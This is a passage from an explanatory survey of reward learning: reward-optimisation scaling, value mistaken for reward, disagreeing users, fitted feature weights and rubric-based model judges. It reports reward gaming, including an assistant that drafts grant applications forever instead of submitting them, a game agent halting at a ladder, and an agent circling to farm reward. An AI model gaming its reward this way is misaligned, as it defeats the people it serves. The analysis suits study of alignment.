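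How far a designer can safely optimise depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

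M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even a perfect judge could do no better than pick the best of those. On average, the best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. With n = 2M, this limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times more data raises it by less than 40 per cent. Keeping K well below ln M leaves information in the data unused, while letting K grow much faster than ln M risks over-optimisation.

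Real answers aren't independent, since a judgement about one also gives information about similar ones. The rule still explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The judge in these experiments was again a reward model, with 70 billion parameters. The fit is good evidence about how one model's errors grow when another model's judgements are treated as correct, but people may be less consistent judges.

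A common precaution is to average several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did. An answer that exploits a fluke in one model is less likely to score well on the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) justifies this practice theoretically and proves that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share, such as a bias towards long answers learned from the same labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model that fits people's past choices well doesn't guarantee good results once a policy optimises the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the finished system with fresh human judgements and prompts designed to make it fail.

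### Mistaking value for reward

Even unlimited comparisons can produce the wrong reward if the learner misunderstands why people chose as they did. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

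In reinforcement learning terms, Alice's choice may depend on an outcome's value, which includes the reward she expects later, not just its immediate reward. The standard method adds up the rewards within each clip and assumes that people compare only those totals. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method counts that future benefit as immediate reward.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show how much damage this can do. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant applies for grants. It receives no reward while it waits for a call for applications, and a call opens with a 1 per cent chance at each step. Each step spent drafting an application gives a reward of −1. Submitting the draft wins a grant, which gives a reward of 100, and the wait begins again. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

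Suppose the learned reward gives 5 for drafting instead of −1, because people like to see an application in progress. Although 5 is only a twentieth of the reward for a grant, drafting forever now earns 5 per step, while applying for grants earns about 1.03. The assistant therefore never submits anything, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward has this effect when the terminal reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

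They also show that standard reward learning can produce the mixture. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state by the value of where each step leads, and the learned reward depends only on the state. With enough data, the learned reward will equal the value function plus a constant. In the grant example, it would be about 97 for drafting and 99 for the grant, relative to 0 for waiting.

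Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe an agent, trained on people's comparisons of clips, that stopped at the top of the ladder. Climbing had looked like progress to those people, so the learned reward function rewarded the agent for being there.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a clip by the quality of the decisions in it. The paper measures this by regret, the expected return lost by not making the best decisions. In one example, the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip it moves towards the goal, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts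 that people will choose each equally often. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

The researchers collected people's preferences about behaviour in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better. Rewards learned with it also led to policies that matched those preferences more closely. However, the model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less plausible in tasks they don't understand well. It also assumes that they ignore luck, but some people would prefer a clip in which somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins.

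*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people do judge by regret, the standard method approximates the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is the shaped reward from the corridor example. It is zero for the best action in each state, so an agent that maximises it exactly will still find the best policy easily.

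The apparent contradiction with the grant example arises because the two analyses assume different judgements. Under the regret model, a person who sees the assistant produce another draft compares the situation after the step with the situation before it. Nothing has improved, the draft reduced the reward by 1, and the assistant lost a step worth 0.97 on average, so the step scores about −2. Under Marklund and colleagues' model, the person likes where the step leads, and the assistant receives learned reward for that again at every step it stays there.

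Small errors in a learned advantage function can also cause problems. If the best action in each of two neighbouring squares scores 0.1 instead of 0, and these actions lead back and forth between the squares, an agent that treats the scores as rewards and doesn't discount can earn more by circling forever than by finishing the task. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest advantage, with no further reinforcement learning. They argue that training chatbots already comes close to this, because the usual procedure scores each reply as if nothing followed it. Scoring replies this way makes more sense if the score is an advantage than if it is a reward.

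Another remedy, which Van Roy describes, is to add the value of a clip's final state to the total reward in the choice model and learn reward and value together. This addresses the cause of the error, but Marklund and colleagues warn that perfectly separating reward from value may be too difficult, and in their example a small error in the separation is enough to cause failure.

### People who disagree

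Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. The Bradley–Terry model then treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's choices. Suppose 60 per cent of users always prefer brief answers and 40 per cent always prefer detailed ones. The model infers a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of brevity. It would infer the same gap if every user slightly preferred brief answers and chose them 60 per cent of the time.

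A policy that maximises this reward ignores the minority. If the reference model gives both kinds of answer equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives brief answers 98 per cent of the time. The comparisons also don't show whether the 40 per cent care much more than the 60 per cent. Pooling can therefore produce a reward that ranks outcomes badly even if each person's choices are perfectly consistent.

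Sometimes no reward fits the pooled choices at all. Take three users who rank three kinds of answer:

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Balanced | Detailed |
| Ben | Balanced | Detailed | Brief |
| Chloe | Detailed | Brief | Balanced |

Two out of three users prefer the brief answer to the balanced one, two out of three prefer the balanced answer to the detailed one, and two out of three prefer the detailed answer to the brief one. The group's preferences are circular even though each user's are transitive. To match these proportions, the Bradley–Terry model would have to give the preferred answer in each pair a reward ln 2 higher than the other's. This is impossible because the differences around the circle must add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

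One alternative is to drop the reward and look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. Rafailov and colleagues mention this idea, called a von Neumann winner, which comes from research on learning without absolute rewards. In this example, a policy that gives each kind of answer a third of the time is a von Neumann winner. But it would still often give Ana a detailed answer, whereas a separate reward for each user would let the model give her a brief one.

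Separate rewards need data from each user. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues trained a robot arm to suit individual users on a simple reaching task, using about half an hour of each person's time. Separate rewards also don't settle questions where one policy affects everybody, such as how cautiously a self-driving car should treat pedestrians. Someone then has to decide how much each person's preferences count, and the comparisons don't determine that.

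### Written features with fitted weights

Each comparison provides little information, so learning a reward from comparisons alone can take many of them. Palan and colleagues start with demonstrations, which narrow down the plausible weights on a list of known features, and then use comparisons to refine those weights. Demonstrations are informative, but they can mislead because robot arms are awkward to control remotely and people may not want a machine to behave as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. In a 15-person study, participants rated the combined method as better at learning what they wanted than inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone.

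The designer can also write down the features and leave only the weights to be learned. Shi and Knox turn loose aims into measurable quantities, then look for the set that is easiest to measure and accounts for all the others. If harsh braking were the only cause of both discomfort and brake wear, measuring the braking would be enough. A standard network-flow algorithm finds this set, provided the designer knows what causes what.

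The program then asks the user to choose between invented outcomes, with each pair designed to rule out about half of the remaining weights. If a traveller values an hour at somewhere between £0 and £16, four questions narrow the range to £1. With n features, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than n. The method assumes that a weighted sum can express the user's preferences. It also assumes that every answer is right, because one mistake could permanently exclude the true weights. Shi and Knox present the theory without an experiment.

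*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a similar approach. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and their conversation produces a short list of features written in Python. The program then generates pairs of outcomes, collects preferences between them and fits the features' weights. The tests used simulators of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, each with two true reward functions.

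For comparison, a language model wrote the whole reward from a very detailed description of what the true reward measured. In the results below, another language model used the same description to choose between the invented outcomes. The scores compare each reward's ranking of 500 trajectories with the true reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| True reward | Model writes the reward | Features with fitted weights |
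|---|---|---|
| Insulin: minimise health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: reduce cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: strict, steady lockdowns | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The detailed description often failed to help. For the first insulin reward, a model scored 0.16 without any description, only slightly worse than the 0.21 scored with the detailed one. When the true reward was average speed, the model could write it down perfectly. The remaining pandemic reward, a trade-off between strictness and infections, was difficult for both methods, although fitted weights did better.

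Both methods had the same description, so the improvement came from how they used it. This may be because a language model can choose between two concrete outcomes more reliably than it can pick numerical weights that imply the right choices. People also seem to have trouble picking weights, judging by the driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked. But all the preferences in this study came from the true reward or from a language model, so we don't yet know whether people can give useful answers about invented outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also measured only how the rewards ranked trajectories and did not train agents on them.

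Like Eureka, *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4 write reward programs and trains a policy on each one, but it has people judge the policies by comparing videos of them. It converts their choices into Elo ratings, and GPT-4 then modifies or combines the higher-rated programs. The search therefore needs no fitness function, and it produces code that people can read. In tests on driving, walking and handling objects, the resulting agents outperformed those from other methods, including Eureka. However, people have to watch a newly trained policy for every candidate reward.

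### Rubrics and model judges

Some objectives are easier to write as principles than as measurable features. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)$$

where c_k is 1 if the judge decides that answer y to prompt x meets criterion k, and 0 otherwise. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for mentioning symptoms that need urgent care and 2 for plain language, and subtract 6 for an invented dose. An answer that met the first two criteria and contained no invented dose would score 7.

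A rubric extends verifiable rewards to qualities that no simple program can check. The weighted sum of the judge's verdicts is a short explicit formula, but the verdicts come from a neural network trained on large amounts of human writing and often on human preferences, so the rubric as a whole is not a closed form in the looser sense. It also shares the weaknesses of other written rewards. An answer can meet every criterion and still be confusing or far too long, and the designer has to choose the weights, which are easy to get wrong, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results suggest.

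A model judge can also apply written principles to pairs of answers and choose the better one, as in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. Van Roy explains that people identify the principles behind their choices, and an AI gives feedback by analysing how well behaviour adheres to them. The resulting comparisons can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues note that this approach, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, needs only weak human supervision, in the form of the written principles.

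AI feedback is cheap, so developers can collect far more of it. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by about 22 per cent. This assumes that the labels reflect the true reward. If the judge consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, more labels will only make the reward model learn that preference more precisely. Even when given a principle such as "be helpful but avoid harm", the judge must decide what counts as harm and how to weigh it against helpfulness, so two judges could follow the same text and produce different rewards.

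People can check some of the judge's work. Van Roy suggests having an AI choose between two long trajectories and give a brief reason, which a person then accepts or rejects. In another proposal, called debate, two AIs argue about which trajectory is better, and a person reads the arguments and decides. Either would take less time than reviewing the full trajectories, but the person would depend on the AIs to bring up whatever matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies its warning to learned objectives too. If the reward stays fixed after training, a sufficiently capable agent may find outcomes that nobody compared. Van Roy's remedy resembles an assistance game, in which the agent keeps learning about the reward as it acts.
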